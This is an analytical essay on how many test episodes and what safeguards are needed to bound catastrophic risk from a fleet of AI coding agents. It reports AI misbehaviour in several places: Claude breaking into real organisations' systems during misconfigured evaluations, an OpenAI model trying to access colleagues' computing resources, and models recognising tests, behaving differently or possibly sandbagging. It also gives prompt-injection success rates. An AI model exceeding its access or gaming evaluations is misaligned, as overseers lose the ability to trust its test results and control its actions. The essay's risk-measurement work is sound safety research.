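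The developer can avoid guessing by measuring the layers together. If it stages 3,000 attempts against the complete set of safeguards and none gets through, the bound of 1 in 1,000 already includes any common causes that those attempts can trigger. The developer can also estimate β by recording how every layer responds to each attempt, even when the first layer has stopped it. In 10,000 attempts, independent layers would both miss about one of them, while layers with a β of 10% would both miss about 11.

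*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats multiplying the effects of separate controls as an approximation and requires a joint model for controls that overlap. Its method gives a simulated warehouse robot a risk score of about 2.6 million. Because the score has no unit of loss or probability, it can help to compare designs but not to check whether a system meets a ceiling.

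Multiplying failure rates is also wrong when each layer guards against a different danger. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes three such layers, and safety requires all three guarantees to hold. If each guarantee fails 1 time in 1,000, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 3 in 1,000. The developer gets this upper limit by adding the three failure rates, just as it adds the shares of different hazards, and the limit holds whether or not the failures are independent. Multiplying the rates would give 1 in a billion, which is the chance that all three guarantees fail together if they are independent.

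### Instances that share one model

The developer could also divide the ceiling equally among its million instances, allowing each a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. The sum of these chances stays under the ceiling whether or not the instances fail together, but it doesn't account for how large a catastrophe can get when they do.

Suppose that once every ten years, on average, an update leads 1,000 instances to make the same dangerous attempt on the same morning, and the agent makes no other attempts. The average is still 100 attempts a year. If the safeguards respond identically to identical attempts, they either stop all 1,000 or miss all 1,000. They would miss all 1,000 about once in 10,000 years, and about 100 of those attempts would then succeed.

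The expected harm is the same as with separate attempts, but the agent looks 100 times safer because the yearly chance of any catastrophe falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. If each successful attempt kills 50 people, the rare event kills 5,000. Under the stricter of the two lines drawn earlier through HSE's limit, an event of that size should happen at most once in 50 million years. The agent would be at 5,000 times the limit, compared with 50 times for separate catastrophes of 50 deaths each. Separate limits for larger events would reveal this, but a limit on the total would not.

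Nagaraj and Lee simulate how much money a company needs to cover recoverable losses from its AI agents in 99% of cases. A company with one agent needs $2,245. With 256 independent agents, it needs $153 per agent, because good and bad outcomes largely cancel out. If the 256 agents share one model, their outcomes are not independent, and the company needs $782 per agent.

That explanation also holds for much larger fleets. Suppose a shared shock has a 3% chance of happening and causes a loss of 1 unit per agent, on top of independent losses that average 0.15 units. In a large fleet the independent losses even out, so the worst 5% of cases include every case with a shock. Three fifths of these worst cases have a shock, so their average loss is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75 units per agent, compared with 0.18 across all cases. Adding more agents doesn't reduce the 0.75.

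Using several different models would help, but Nagaraj and Lee find that it may not be enough if agents react to each other. They simulated agents that did not share a model, and assumed that agents follow their peers more closely under stress. The average loss in the worst 5% of cases was still about 70% higher than the overall average. The result depends on this assumption, which Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge experiments have not yet confirmed.

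Problems can also spread from one agent to the next. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, an outbreak stays small if each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average. If the average is two, a large outbreak reaches about 80% of the fleet. Dividing the fleet into 16 isolated groups limits an outbreak that starts in one group to about 5% of the fleet, but one that starts in every group at once can still reach about 80%.

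### One budget for the whole fleet

Harm can also build up across a fleet while every agent stays within its own limit. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes keeping one running total of losses for all of an organisation's agents. Before an agent acts, a program outside its control estimates the loss that would remain after any refund or repair. The program refuses the action if adding this loss to the total would exceed the organisation's budget.

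Mohammadi tested the idea on a simulated fleet of 50 purchasing agents. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, and their company tolerates $250,000 of unrecoverable loss over a trading day. On average, the company can recover 75% of an order's value. At some point, a price alert briefly makes every agent far more likely to buy. The account charges each order 52% of its value, and the loss on the order should stay below that amount in 95% of cases.

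When only individual agents had limits, the fleet exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. The factor rose to 9.7 with 200 agents and 48 with 1,000. With the shared budget, none of the 300 runs exceeded the limit, and the average loss was about 0.48 times the limit regardless of fleet size.

The figure of 48 is high partly because Mohammadi kept the limit at $250,000 while the fleet grew 20-fold, which made the overshoot grow 20-fold too. A real company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably accept a larger loss. But a public risk ceiling stays fixed as the number of instances grows, so the comparison is fair in that case.

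A common account would work better than fixed equal shares. With equal shares, each of the 50 agents would get $5,000, but the charge for a typical $15,000 order is $7,800, so most orders would be refused even on quiet days. A common account lets busy agents use what idle ones leave, but one faulty group of agents can use up the whole budget. In the simulation, also limiting each group to 60% of the budget raised the share of work that a group without the fault could complete from 48% to 89%.

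The budget also blocks some work. It let all routine orders through before the alert but only 14% of the orders that the alert set off, and once the budget ran out, ordinary orders had to wait too. Stopping the fleet only after losses had reached the limit worked less well. The average loss was 1.03 times the limit with instant information and 2.2 times the limit when the information was delayed by the length of the buying rush.

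The main weakness is the estimate of each action's loss. When Mohammadi halved the charges, 32% of runs exceeded the limit. When the alert also cut the recoverable share from 75% to 25%, 59% exceeded it, although the account still showed the fleet within its budget. Raising the charges once the program detected the problem helped only if it reacted almost at once. Multiplying average factors involves the same mistake of using estimates that are accurate on ordinary days but not on the day that matters.

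Shared triggers seem common. Mohammadi examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks for agents. In one benchmark, a single instruction planted in a shared resource produced the same outside action in 84% of runs on average, even though the agents worked on different tasks. These were test environments, and Mohammadi classified the actions by keywords, so the exact percentage may not carry over to real deployments.

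The coding agent's developer could keep a similar account in units of probability. It would start the year with 0.01 and deduct each action's estimated chance of causing a catastrophe. A rule that allowed any action with a chance below 1 in a million could let through 10,000 such actions, one from each of 1% of the instances, and these could use up the year's ceiling in a morning. The account would stop them if the estimates were right, but nobody can yet reliably distinguish a command with a 1 in a million chance of disaster from one with a 1 in 100,000 chance. The developer would have to set a deduction for each broad class of action, using the precursors it has recorded for that class, and make the largest deduction for unfamiliar actions.

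## Calculating how many test episodes are needed

To stay under its ceiling, the coding agent can cause a catastrophe in at most 1 of every 365 billion episodes. A developer that relies on testing alone must run enough episodes without a catastrophe to rule out any higher rate.

### The rule of three

An agent with failure rate p completes n independent episodes without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability is 5%, so the number of episodes needed comes from

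(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −2.996, and the denominator is very close to −p when p is small, so n is about 3/p. Conversely, n clean episodes support an upper bound on p of about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is accurate enough even at a target of 1 in 1,000, where it gives 3,000 episodes and the exact answer is 2,995.

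| Target rate per episode | Clean episodes needed | Time the deployed coding agent takes to run as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | 3,000 | 26 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | 30,000 | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | 300,000 | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million (10⁻⁶) | 3 million | 7 hours |
| 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | 30 million | 3 days |
| 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) | 300 million | 30 days |
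| 1 in 1 billion (10⁻⁹) | 3 billion | 300 days |
| 1 in 10 billion (10⁻¹⁰) | 30 billion | 8 years |
| 1 in 100 billion (10⁻¹¹) | 300 billion | 82 years |
| 1 in 1 trillion (10⁻¹²) | 3 trillion | 822 years |

The number of episodes needed depends much less on the confidence level than on the target rate. The 3 in the rule becomes 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%, but a target ten times stricter always needs ten times as many episodes. The rule also assumes that episodes are independent and that the test contains each kind of task in the same proportion as real use, a requirement that Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, places on any statistical test of an AI system.

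Lenient targets are easy to test. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, propose an acceptance test for control software that a customer cannot inspect, such as a supplier's program for running a radio network. They try it on simulated robots, where a run fails if the robot doesn't complete its task or exceeds a set safety budget. The software passes if the test shows with 90% confidence that its failure rate is at most 5%, and 45 runs without a failure are enough to show this. They ran 10,000 per setting, and one program never exceeded its safety budget, which supports an upper bound of about 4 in 10,000 for that kind of failure. A 5% limit may be fine for a robot that sometimes misses its goal, but the coding agent would fail 182 million times a year at that rate.

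### 300 years of deployment

The target rate p is the ceiling R divided by the year's exposure N. Putting p = R/N into the rule of three gives

n = 3/p = (3/R) × N.

The developer has to test the agent on 3/R times as many episodes as it will run in a year, where R is the ceiling on the annual rate of catastrophes. If R is 1 in 100, that is 300 years' worth of deployment, or about 1.1 trillion episodes. If R is 1 in 5,000, the criterion that Britain's HSE applies to accidents with 50 or more deaths, it is 15,000 years' worth, or 55 trillion episodes.

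The ratio of 3/R to the yearly total doesn't depend on the size of the service or the unit of exposure. The developer needs 548 billion agent-hours of testing, which is again 300 times the yearly total. A small service with 1,000 instances and the same ceiling would need only 1.1 billion episodes, but running that many in normal use would take 300 years.

R is the expected number of catastrophes, so it can be larger than one. If a developer runs as many test episodes as there will be in a year of deployment and sees no catastrophe, it can claim only that the expected number is below three a year. To claim a lower limit, it would need to run more test episodes than there will be in a year of deployment.

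*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, reached the same conclusion for software with failure limits like those in aviation. To show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would have to run a single copy for 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 34 years.

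Butler and Finelli also looked for ways around the problem. One was to extrapolate from how quickly testers find and fix faults, but this also needs far too much testing. Another was to have several teams write the same program separately and multiply the versions' failure rates. That works only if the versions fail independently, which no feasible experiment can show at such low rates. The coding agent's developer faces the same difficulty with safeguards that might fail together.

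*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) applied the rule of three to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

The 275-million-mile driving test is far smaller than the coding agent's. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so the test equals about 48 minutes of the country's driving. It is so short because the standard is human driving, which kills about 33,000 people a year. The required test length, 3/R, is less than a ten-thousandth of a year when R is 33,000, compared with 300 years when R is 0.01.

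### Crediting the safeguards

The developer needs far fewer test episodes if it tests for dangerous attempts instead of catastrophes. Under the safeguard and harm factors assumed earlier, the coding agent is allowed at most one dangerous attempt per 36.5 million episodes. By the rule of three, the developer then needs about 110 million episodes without a dangerous attempt, or 11 days of deployment volume. If the bounds for all three factors must hold simultaneously at 95% confidence, it needs about 150 million episodes, or 15 days.

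At half an hour per episode, 110 million episodes take 55 million agent-hours. A million instances running continuously would finish them in a little over two days.

The total cost of testing depends on the cost per episode, and estimates of that vary widely. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a report on detecting when an update has made an agent worse, puts a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15. Elsewhere it gives a range of $0.01 to $1 per trial, and Bhardwaj's own 7,605 trials cost $227, or about 3 cents each.

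| Price per episode | 110 million episodes | 1.1 trillion episodes |
|---|---|---|
| $0.03 | $3.3 million | $33 billion |
| $1 | $110 million | $1.1 trillion |
| $5 | $550 million | $5.5 trillion |
| $15 | $1.6 billion | $16 trillion |

An episode of 100 actions is probably nearer the bottom of this table than the top. The price per episode matters less than it seems, because the developer also pays it for every episode in deployment. If a test episode costs the same as one in deployment, testing with the safeguards credited adds 3% to the cost of running the agent for its first year, while testing without them costs 300 times as much as that year.

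The real figure would be higher than 3%, because many episodes would need realistic simulations of hospitals or banks, and the developer would have to check every episode for dangerous attempts. At one minute per episode, checking by hand would take about 900 working years, so software would have to do most of it.

### Tests with failures

Over 110 million episodes, even a fairly safe agent may make a dangerous attempt. One attempt raises the upper bound but doesn't prove that the agent misses its target.

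For rare, independent events, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing k or fewer when the expected number is μ:

e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2 + … + μᵏ/k!).

The developer finds the μ at which this chance is 5%, then divides it by the number of episodes to get the upper bound on the failure rate. With no failures, μ is 3.00, which gives the rule of three again. It is 4.74 for one failure and 7.75 for three. A developer that sees one failure in 110 million episodes has an upper bound of 1 in 23 million, which is above the target of 1 in 36.5 million. To meet the target with one failure, it needs 173 million episodes in total.

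Each failure increases the number of runs needed, though the number of extra runs per failure levels off. For their 5% limit, GS and colleagues need 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 132 with three and 2,275 with 100. In the last case, the software failed in 4.4% of its runs, which is so close to the limit that it takes a lot of data to tell the two rates apart.

One suggestion is to extend a test only when early results are promising. This saves effort, but unless the developer adjusts the limits, its actual confidence will be lower than it states. Suppose the developer stops after 110 million episodes if there were no attempts, and otherwise continues to 173 million and passes the agent if there was at most one attempt in total. An agent whose rate is exactly at the target would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The developer can avoid this by fixing the stopping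 points in advance and using stricter limits at each.

A developer that sees a dangerous attempt will usually want to fix the agent and continue testing. Strictly, the episode count then restarts at zero, because the earlier episodes came from a different agent. If the fix was small, most of those episodes may still be informative, but the developer cannot drop the failure and keep counting the clean ones without evidence that the fix changed nothing else.

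### Why good agents fail

An agent that is only somewhat safer than it needs to be usually fails a zero-failure test. If the target rate is p, the agent's true rate is q, and the test has 3/p episodes, the agent passes with probability about e^(−3q/p). An agent with half the target rate passes 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the target rate passes 74% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, an agent needs a rate about 58 times lower than the target, since ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 is 58.4.

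For the coding agent, this means a true rate of about one attempt in 2.1 billion episodes, instead of one in 36.5 million. The developer can reduce the necessary margin by deciding in advance to allow some attempts and running a longer test.

| Dangerous attempts allowed | Upper limit on the expected number | Episodes needed | Margin needed to pass 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 110 million | 58 times better than the target |
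| 1 | 4.74 | 173 million | 13 times |
| 3 | 7.75 | 283 million | 5.7 times |
| 10 | 16.96 | 619 million | 2.7 times |

The best test length depends on how safe the developer expects its agent to be. If it expects a failure rate 100 times lower than the acceptable rate, it should choose the shortest test, which allows no failures. If it expects a rate only about five times lower, that test has about a 45% chance of failing an acceptable agent, so a test of at least 283 million episodes would be better.

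An agent can fail a test even when its observed failure rate is below the limit. GS and colleagues rejected a program that failed in 4.6% of 10,000 runs, under their 5% limit, because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1%. Nobody had shown that its true failure rate was above 5%. Bhardwaj proposes a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests with too few runs to decide. The coding agent's million clean episodes would be inconclusive for any of the targets discussed here.

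### Counting Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives counts from a real example. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. In the runs that went wrong, Claude's task was to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

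Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. In one of them, four runs of the same evaluation attacked the same company, so the three incidents involved six runs.

| What counts as a failure | Number | Observed rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An incident | 3 | 1 in 47,002 | 1 in 18,000 |
| A run | 6 | 1 in 23,501 | 1 in 12,000 |

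Neither bound is quite sound. The Poisson calculation assumes independent failures, but four of the six failures happened because a fictional company in the exercise shared its name with a real website. Counting incidents instead of runs fixes this in the numerator, but the denominator still includes many repetitions of the same evaluations. A proper calculation would use the number of independent situations that Claude faced, which is probably much smaller than 141,006.

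The news site BTW Media objects to calculating any rate from these numbers, because the runs differ in model, benchmark and configuration. That is a good reason not to use the result as a general failure rate. The runs also lacked the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released models, and the task was to attack something. Multiplying 1 in 47,002 by the coding agent's 3.65 billion episodes would give 78,000 break-ins a year, but hardly any of its users ask it to break into anything. The rate is still useful as a measure of how often evaluations of this kind, set up this way, ended in a real break-in.

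In September, Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and that these contained a fourth incident. An agent's developer will also undercount if its detector misses attempts. If it detects only three in four, the developer needs a third more clean episodes to establish the same upper bound on the rate of attempts.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million, with an upper bound of 1 in 53 million. Taken at face value, this rate would meet the coding agent's target for dangerous attempts.

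The rate was lower than in July because the denominator had grown 3,400-fold, mostly with transcripts that the first scan did not flag, not because Claude had become thousands of times safer. In a simulated version of one kind of misconfigured exercise, Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The same sort of behaviour can therefore look near-certain or almost impossible, depending on how often the test includes the situation that triggers it.

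### The chance that the next year is clean

To calculate how likely the agent is to operate for its first year without a catastrophe, a developer needs a prior, because an upper bound on the failure rate doesn't directly give that probability. The prior is an estimate, made before the test, of how likely each possible failure rate is. The developer then uses Bayes' rule to update the prior with the test results.

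The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean episodes, the probability that the next m are also clean is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

If m equals n, this is almost exactly one half, so however long the clean test was, the agent has only an even chance of completing the same number of episodes again without a catastrophic action.

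*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses this kind of reasoning to argue against claims of extreme reliability. If someone knows nothing about a program in advance and has seen it run for t hours without failure, they can give it only a 50% chance of running another t hours without failure.

After 1 million clean test episodes, the coding agent would have about a 1 in 3,650 chance of completing its first year without a catastrophe. To raise this to 99%, the developer would need 99 years' worth of clean test episodes. The rule of three requires 300 years' worth because it uses a failure rate near the top of the range that remains possible, whereas this calculation averages over the whole range.

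However, the uniform prior implies a 50% chance that the agent will cause a catastrophe in its first episode, which is far more pessimistic than anyone believes. A developer could choose a more optimistic prior, but at such low rates the prior can easily determine the result before any testing starts.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference lets a developer specify only the part of its prior that it can defend, and then calculate with the least favourable prior that fits that part. Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo use this method in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013) for cases where there is some reason to think that a program cannot fail at all.

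Suppose the coding agent's developer is 90% sure that a catastrophe is impossible, because the agent has no access to any system where it could cause one. The other 10% covers the possibility that the access controls are faulty, and the developer makes no claim about the failure rate in that case. A long test would almost certainly have revealed a high failure rate, and an extremely low rate adds little risk. The worst case is in between, at about one failure in n episodes, where n is the number of episodes in the test. An agent with that rate still has a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure.

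If c is the developer's initial confidence that catastrophe is impossible, the expected number of catastrophes in the next N episodes is at most

0.37 × (1 − c)/c × N/n.

To bring this down to 0.01 with c at 90%, the developer needs about 4 years' worth of clean episodes, or 15 billion. It needs 37 years' worth with c at 50%, and about four and a half months' worth with c at 99%, all far below 300 years.

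Nearly all of the reduction in test episodes comes from the developer's initial confidence. A developer that is 99% sure catastrophe is impossible already thinks the chance of one this year is no more than 1%, before running any tests. It therefore has to justify the 99% with other evidence, such as an independent review of the agent's access rights, and it cannot use the same test episodes to support both the prior and the update.

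The claim that failure is impossible is also a strong one. If the developer is 90% sure only that the rate is at most half the target, that rate can take up half of the allowed maximum, and the testing needed doubles to about 8 years' worth. Even 90% confidence would be hard to defend for an agent with broad access to the internet. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that good design methods, formal proofs or a developer's record with similar products could make up for missing test time in supporting a claim as extreme as one failure in a billion hours.

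## When test episodes do not represent deployment

A test of 110 million clean episodes supports the coding agent's limit on dangerous attempts only if the episodes are independent and match real use, the developer notices every failure, and the agent behaves in use as it did in the test. If any of these conditions doesn't hold, the formula still gives an upper bound, but that bound is wrong.

### A thousand runs of the same task

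Suppose a developer runs each of 1,000 test tasks 1,000 times and sees no failure. If all the runs were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 in 1 million on the failure rate. But runs of the same task tend to have similar results. The within-task correlation measures this similarity. It is 0 if runs of a task are independent and 1 if they always have the same result. When failures are rare, it is roughly the chance that a second run of a task fails, given that the first one did.

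With m runs per task and a correlation of ρ, a test is worth fewer independent runs than it contains. The number shrinks by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With 1,000 runs per task and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is about 51. The million runs then provide as much information as about 20,000 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 1.5 in 10,000.

For example, suppose the agent fails 5% of the time on a few kinds of task and never on any others, which gives a correlation of about 0.05. Running each test task a thousand times would almost certainly expose any of the bad kind. But the test set has only 1,000 tasks, so even if the agent never fails on them, up to 3 in 1,000 tasks in real use could still be of the bad kind. The overall failure rate could then be as high as 1.5 in 10,000, and running the same tasks again would not lower that limit.

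The developer can get much more from a million runs by spreading them over more tasks.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Worth in independent runs | Upper bound if all runs are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 1 million | 1 in 333,000 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 690,000 | 1 in 230,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 168,000 | 1 in 56,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,500 |

These figures are approximate because the exact bound depends on how failures are spread over the tasks. They also assume that the developer knows the correlation, which is impossible to estimate from a test with no failures. Such a result fits a correlation of 0 as well as a correlation of 1, so the bound for 1,000 runs of each of 1,000 tasks could be anything from 3 in 1 million to 3 in 1,000.

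The cautious choice is to count tasks instead of runs. The developer could also estimate the correlation between runs from minor failures. If 40 of the 50 minor failures in a test come from two tasks, the runs are far from independent. But catastrophic failures may cluster more or less than minor ones, so this estimate needs a margin for error.

Different tasks can also be near-copies of each other. At ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.05, the coding agent's developer would need 160 million episodes covering 16 million tasks. The developer would probably have a language model write most of the tasks. If the model used 500 templates, outcomes could be correlated across tasks from the same template, and the test might provide little more information than 500 independent tasks.

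### Real use with no counterpart in the tests

Suppose a share w of real episodes is of a kind that the tests don't include. The tests limit the failure rate on all other episodes, but the agent could fail on every episode in the untested share. For n clean test episodes, the upper bound across all use is therefore about

3/n + w.

The bound can't fall below w, however many test episodes the developer runs. If 1% of the coding agent's episodes have no counterpart in the tests, the results can't rule out 36.5 million dangerous attempts a year. To stay within the limit of 1 in 36.5 million episodes, the developer could leave at most 100 episodes a year uncovered, even if the agent made no dangerous attempts in the rest.

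An agent is unlikely to fail on every unfamiliar task, so a developer might assume a lower failure rate on these tasks. If untested episodes make up 1% of use and fail at most 1,000 times as often as tested ones, the overall failure rate is at most about 11 times the tested rate. The developer then needs about 11 times as many test episodes, plus some evidence for the figure of 1,000. The developer could instead restrict the agent to an operational design domain, as Khlaaf recommends, and have it refuse all other tasks. Then w is the share of use made up of unfamiliar tasks that the agent accepts by mistake.

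Tests that cover every kind of task can still include them in the wrong proportions. Wiesbrock gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the program's true accuracy there is 90.7%. Both testers could have found this figure by weighting their separate results for cats and dogs by the real proportions, which are the operational profile in this example.

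Wiesbrock shows how to build a profile for a driverless train. The developer lists what the train can encounter, such as signals, road crossings and kinds of weather, and estimates how often each occurs. The developer also describes how these depend on each other, for example that summer is warmer than winter. Software combines this information into probabilities for whole situations, so the developer doesn't have to estimate every combination by hand. Testers then draw their cases from these probabilities.

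This is much harder for an agent that can work on almost any software. If we describe a coding task by ten features, such as its length and the agent's access rights, with ten possible values each, there are 10 billion combinations. That is nearly three times the number of episodes the coding agent runs in a year, so most combinations would occur rarely or never. These may well include the dangerous ones, such as an agent with administrator rights in a hospital whose backups have failed. An error in how the profile models the dependencies between features could make such a combination look a thousand times rarer than it is.

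The profile also changes over time. Users give an agent longer tasks as they come to trust it, and the code it writes becomes part of the environment it works in months later.

Developers have no agreed way to tell when a set of agent tests is complete enough. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that they rely on project-specific judgements, such as grouping similar requests or testing unusual cases. It also cites a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7–8% of tests concerned matters such as security, privacy and resilience.

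A developer can at least estimate w from usage records. A method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good uses the share of sampled episodes that are the only one of their kind to estimate the chance that the next episode will be of a new kind. If 2,000 of 1 million sampled episodes are unique in this way, that chance is about 0.2%. The estimate depends on how finely the developer sorts episodes into kinds. To show that w is below 1 in 36.5 million, the developer would have to check about 110 million real episodes and find a counterpart for every one. A new agent also has no usage records before its launch.

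Developers often discover a gap in their tests only when something goes wrong in deployment, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model tried to log in to other employees' computing resources without good reason. The replay is good evidence about failures that had already occurred, but it doesn't show how many other kinds of failure remain untested.

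### Missed failures and false alarms

A grader, whether a person or a program, may notice only a share s of the real failures. This share is its sensitivity. An agent with failure rate p then produces visible failures at a rate of s × p. After n episodes without a visible failure, s × p is at most about 3/n, so the upper bound on p is

3 / (n × s).

A grader that detects half of all dangerous attempts doubles the number of episodes needed, from 110 million to 220 million. If nobody knows the grader's sensitivity, the test gives no bound.

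The developer can measure sensitivity by planting failures in test records. A grader that finds all of 30 independent planted failures has a sensitivity of at least 90%, at 95% confidence. But testers can plant only failures they have thought of, and the grader may be worse at finding others. Huo and colleagues point out that agents can fail silently, where an ordinary program might stop with an error, and that an early mistake may not show until many steps later. Several responses to the same request can also be acceptable, so the grader can't just compare an agent's work with a single reference answer.

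False alarms make an agent look more dangerous than it is. If a grader wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless episodes, it will raise 11,000 false alarms over 110 million episodes. An agent exactly at the limit would make about three dangerous attempts in that many episodes. If every alarm counted as a failure, an agent that made no dangerous attempts would appear to fail at 3,650 times the limit.

Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't help much. Their number varies by chance, typically by about 105 in either direction, far more than the three real attempts. Even if the developer knew the false-alarm rate exactly and counted exactly 11,000 alarms, it could claim only that the attempt rate was below about 1 in 630,000, a bound nearly 60 times too weak.

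People therefore have to review the alarms. At ten minutes each, this takes about 1,800 hours, or roughly one person's working year, which a large developer can easily pay for. But if the reviewers wrongly uphold 1 in 1,000 false alarms, about 11 will remain, and an agent that made no attempts will fail a test that allows none. If they wrongly dismiss a fifth of the real attempts, sensitivity falls by a fifth. A developer close to its launch date has a reason to dismiss doubtful cases, so it should set the review criteria before anyone sees the alarms.

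These corrections multiply. With ten runs per task, a within-task correlation of 0.05 and a grader that detects three in four attempts, 110 million clean episodes provide as much evidence as about 57 million independent, perfectly graded ones. The upper bound is then about 1 in 19 million, nearly twice the limit.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-chosen task can give a misleading result if the model detects that it is being tested. In its December 2026 account of how it measures alignment, OpenAI warns that this could make its estimates of misbehaviour too low or too high. It cites a study in which models complied with warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, a result OpenAI found somewhat surprising.

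*OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behaviour on a safety test called "Respecting Warnings" with their behaviour in similar situations from anonymised Codex records. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being in a test in 57.0–83.7% of test cases but only 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

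The models had high rates of metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the scenario, such as how someone will grade the answer. A model can metagame and still guess wrong about what the test measures. Models succeeded 46.1% of the time overall, 61.3% when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Those in the last group may have mistaken the warning for a malicious instruction and ignored it on purpose.

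Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only approximately match test cases to real ones, and that six models are a small sample. The test was still useful for comparing models, because models that did better on it also tended to do better in real use.

If models behave worse in tests than in deployment, an upper bound based on those tests is too pessimistic, which is inconvenient but safe. Other evidence suggests that models can behave better in tests. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), all 20 models became less willing to start a war when researchers told them they were in an alignment test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) suggests that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it has noticed that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

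If the agent fails k times as often in real use as in tests, the upper bound on its failure rate in real use is k × 3/n. Hsu and Arnesen's results don't provide a value of k for catastrophes. Their models failed the test about half the time, and the gap between tests and real use for such a common failure is almost no evidence of the gap for a failure that occurs once in tens of millions of episodes.

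A developer can look for signs of the problem by giving the agent the same task in two versions, one of which looks more like a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) calls the difference between the two safety scores the "Safety Validity Gap". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses another check, comparing how often a model mentions being tested during safety evaluations with how often it does so in real use. A large difference suggests that the tests look artificial, but the report notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

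*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all six models studied, a simple statistical classifier could partly distinguish test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 continued real conversations, its rates of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, while the gap was much larger in traditional tests. But newer models are better at spotting artificial details, so they may recognise tests that earlier models did not. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising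 tests than GPT-6 Astra.

According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that a model could deliberately underperform in a test of dangerous abilities. A model might also misbehave so rarely that no feasible sample of episodes would include a case.

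### Attackers who wait for approval

Attackers decide how often an agent meets hostile material, so no operational profile can fix that frequency in advance. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives success rates for two kinds of attack on GPT-5.6 Sol. Direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the model's instructions, worked about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks, in which someone hides instructions in material such as an email or web page, worked 3.77% of the time.

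These are rates per attack in OpenAI's test environments, not probabilities of a breach in real use. If they held for the coding agent, and every successful indirect attack led to a dangerous attempt, about 2,650 indirect attacks a year, or one per 1.4 million episodes, would use up its allowance of 100 attempts.

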